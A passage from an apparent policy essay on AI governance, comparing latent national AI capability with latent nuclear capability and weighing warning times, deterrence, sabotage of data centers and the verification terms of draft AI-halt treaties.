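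Neither draft gives a warning time, but we can estimate a range from the stages of a program. In the fast case for Germany, with the frontier frozen, the government needs two months to get money and powers, 13 to build a cluster, four to train a first model and two to close the gap. Observers who spotted the site three months into construction would have about 16 months' warning. If they noticed it only once the cluster was running, they would have six.

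Warning time would be even shorter if the state converted a cluster it already used for something else. Japan could have such a cluster once Noetra's center opens. A training run on its chips would exceed the draft's limit within hours, although producing a leading model would take months. Hedging with installed chips therefore shortens warning time more than hedging with trained staff or spare grid connections does.

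Only monitoring inside the data center can ensure that chips meant for running finished models aren't used for training. Training requires much faster links between chips, so inspectors could fit slow cables that prevent it but still let the chips run models. Belfield suggests building similar limits into the chips, along with location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote checks and want inspectors or tamper-proof cameras on site. A state outside the agreement would allow neither, so warning about its program would have to come from satellites, suppliers, spies and defectors.

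### Can a latent state deter others?

A latent state might also use its capability as a threat. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann identifies three ways such a threat can work.

| Mechanism | What the rival fears | Nuclear example | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
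| Proliferation | The state will build a weapon | In 1961 Egypt's president promised to get the bomb if Israel did | "If you break the agreement, we will build our own frontier model" |
| Delayed attack | The state will build a weapon during a war and use it | Japan could arm itself in a long conflict with China | A model built during a conflict and used for cyberattacks |
| Doubt | The state may already have a weapon | In 1991 the American commander feared Iraq might have a bomb | A secret model stronger than anything the state has shown |

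Each mechanism faces obstacles. Punishment comes late, so a rival may not think that far ahead, may give little weight to a distant punishment, or may hope to stop the program first. Carrying out the threat would also bring sanctions on the state that made it and damage its alliances, which makes the threat harder to believe. The threat may also provoke the attack or arms race it was supposed to prevent.

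A latent nuclear capability is more likely to deter rivals if they know that the state can make fissile material, the stakes are high enough to make its threat credible, and the state shows that it will not arm if left alone. Showing restraint is essential for deterrence by proliferation, since a rival that expects a bomb anyway has no reason to hold back, but it weakens deterrence by doubt. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are especially well placed to meet these conditions.

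The history of preventive attacks shows why restraint matters. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. Attackers usually strike before a plant is operating, when they risk less radioactive contamination. They also prefer a program they can cripple by hitting one site, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Israel's prime minister justified the raid on Iraq by arguing that Iraq would otherwise inevitably have built nuclear bombs.

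In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann concludes that latent nuclear capability can strengthen deterrence but can also set off conflict and arms races, depending largely on whether a program looks restrained. Pakistan became more determined to arm once it believed that India had brought nuclear weapons into the region. South Korea's latent capability did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, probably because North Korea was more worried about the United States.

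The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark are more pessimistic. Their statistical study of latent states found that latency invites coercion but does not produce deterrence, and they expected it to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Fuhrmann objects that earlier studies, including one of his own, did not separate the conditions in which latency should deter from those in which it should fail. The objection is fair, and Iran fits both accounts because it had the technology but never convinced its enemies that it would show restraint.

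### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Deterrence by proliferation has the clearest AI counterpart. During a halt, neither leader would want another frontier developer to emerge, so Japan or a European coalition could threaten to build a model if either leader cheated. But this threat would take longer to carry out than its nuclear equivalent. Japan could build a crude bomb in about a year, by one American estimate, while its fastest route to matching a frozen AI frontier takes 19 months and depends on American chips. Washington could therefore stop Japan before it finished the model.

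It might also fail for the same reason South Korea's did. An American government willing to cheat because it feared China would probably do so even if Japan might follow.

The threat of a delayed attack is weaker with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb built late in a war could still destroy a city, but a second-best AI model built that late might add little to the cyberattacks a state could already carry out. The two cases would be more alike only if frontier models became decisive weapons, but then a rival that already had one could probably win before the latecomer finished building its own.

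Doubt about whether a state has passed the frontier would arise easily in AI, because developers already keep their strongest models private and outsiders cannot inspect a model from a satellite. Suspicion would fall mainly on states with large clusters, though, because few would believe that a country with a few thousand chips had secretly passed the frontier. Doubt is also the most dangerous mechanism, since a state that encourages such suspicion gives others a reason to attack it.

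Data centers would be easier targets than nuclear plants. They contain no radioactive material, and Scher and colleagues expect members could shut them down without much collateral damage. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 showed that a state at war will strike them. A trained model is harder to destroy than its data center, because its owner can copy the parameters to another site in advance.

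### Deterring or sabotaging a rival's project

Some strategists want to make the threat of attack explicit. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this proposal, no state would seek AI dominance because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by striking data centers.

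Katzke and Futerman had described the underlying danger a few months earlier. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have to act before the project finishes, because afterwards they could no longer deter the owner. They see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they can win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible on the scale required. They treat this as an argument for cooperation, not for planning attacks.

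The Scher draft treaty would let a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take preventive steps, called "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. It would also have to explain its aims publicly, stop when the danger ended and submit to a review by the executive council. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

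All such schemes face serious objections. Nobody knows which cluster or training run marks the point of no return, so a government could strike too early or too late. Rendall and colleagues add that poor information about AI capabilities could lead both sides in a crisis to expect victory. Scher and colleagues base preventive strikes on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would reject extending it to a training run.

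The threat of attack is also hard to believe when the latent state has powerful allies. A Chinese attack on a data center in Germany would risk war with NATO. An American attack there is almost unthinkable, though the United States could do much the same damage by cutting off chips. The UAE would have more reason to worry, since Iran has already attacked it.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of escalation. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli cyberweapon, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. A similar attack could corrupt a training run, and the victim might mistake the damage for one of the many faults that large clusters normally suffer. But sabotage mostly just delays a program. Fuhrmann notes that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild destroyed nuclear sites within a few years. Some historians also argue that Israel's 1981 raid pushed Iraq into a larger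 secret weapons program.

### Options for treaty designers

Guaranteed access to AI would reduce the incentive to hedge. Under the Scher draft, members could keep using existing models and develop specialized systems for fields such as medicine. After the American cut-off of June 2026, few governments would rely on a promise alone. A stronger guarantee would let members keep copies of approved models in their own inspected data centers, where no supplier could switch them off. During a halt, this would be a fairly small burden on the leaders, because models would not go out of date every few months. But a member that left the agreement could use its copies as a head start, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody trained them further.

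Designers could also limit hedging directly, although members would find it hard to accept a limit strict enough to give long warning. To ensure that every member needed at least a year for a training run the size of Grok 4's, an agreement would have to cap each country at about 40,000 H100-class chips, assuming they ran at JUPITER's speed. Noetra's planned center alone would have more than four times that capacity. If methods kept improving, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

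Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. They chose to keep the chips and let the executive council limit annual production. Since most members will want plenty of chips, it seems more practical to control how chips are used than how many each country has. A buildup of trained people or grid connections would give much longer warning, so an agreement could leave them unrestricted.

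An agreement has to account for chips before it can control their use. The Scher draft gives members 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, then requires updates every 90 days and notice of every transfer. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from six companies and add random audits later. Even good accounts would leave room for cheating, because an error of 1 percent in Stanford HAI's count of the world's stock would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the size of Noetra's center. Auditors should therefore concentrate on finding missing chips that someone could have gathered in one place.

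Members need to agree in advance on how to respond to a crash program, since they may have only six months to act once someone detects it. The Scher draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. Inspectors can enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, but both the United States and China have to approve the inspection, so either could block the inspection of an ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government can damage relations. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by making some inspections automatic, for example whenever a large shipment of chips goes missing.
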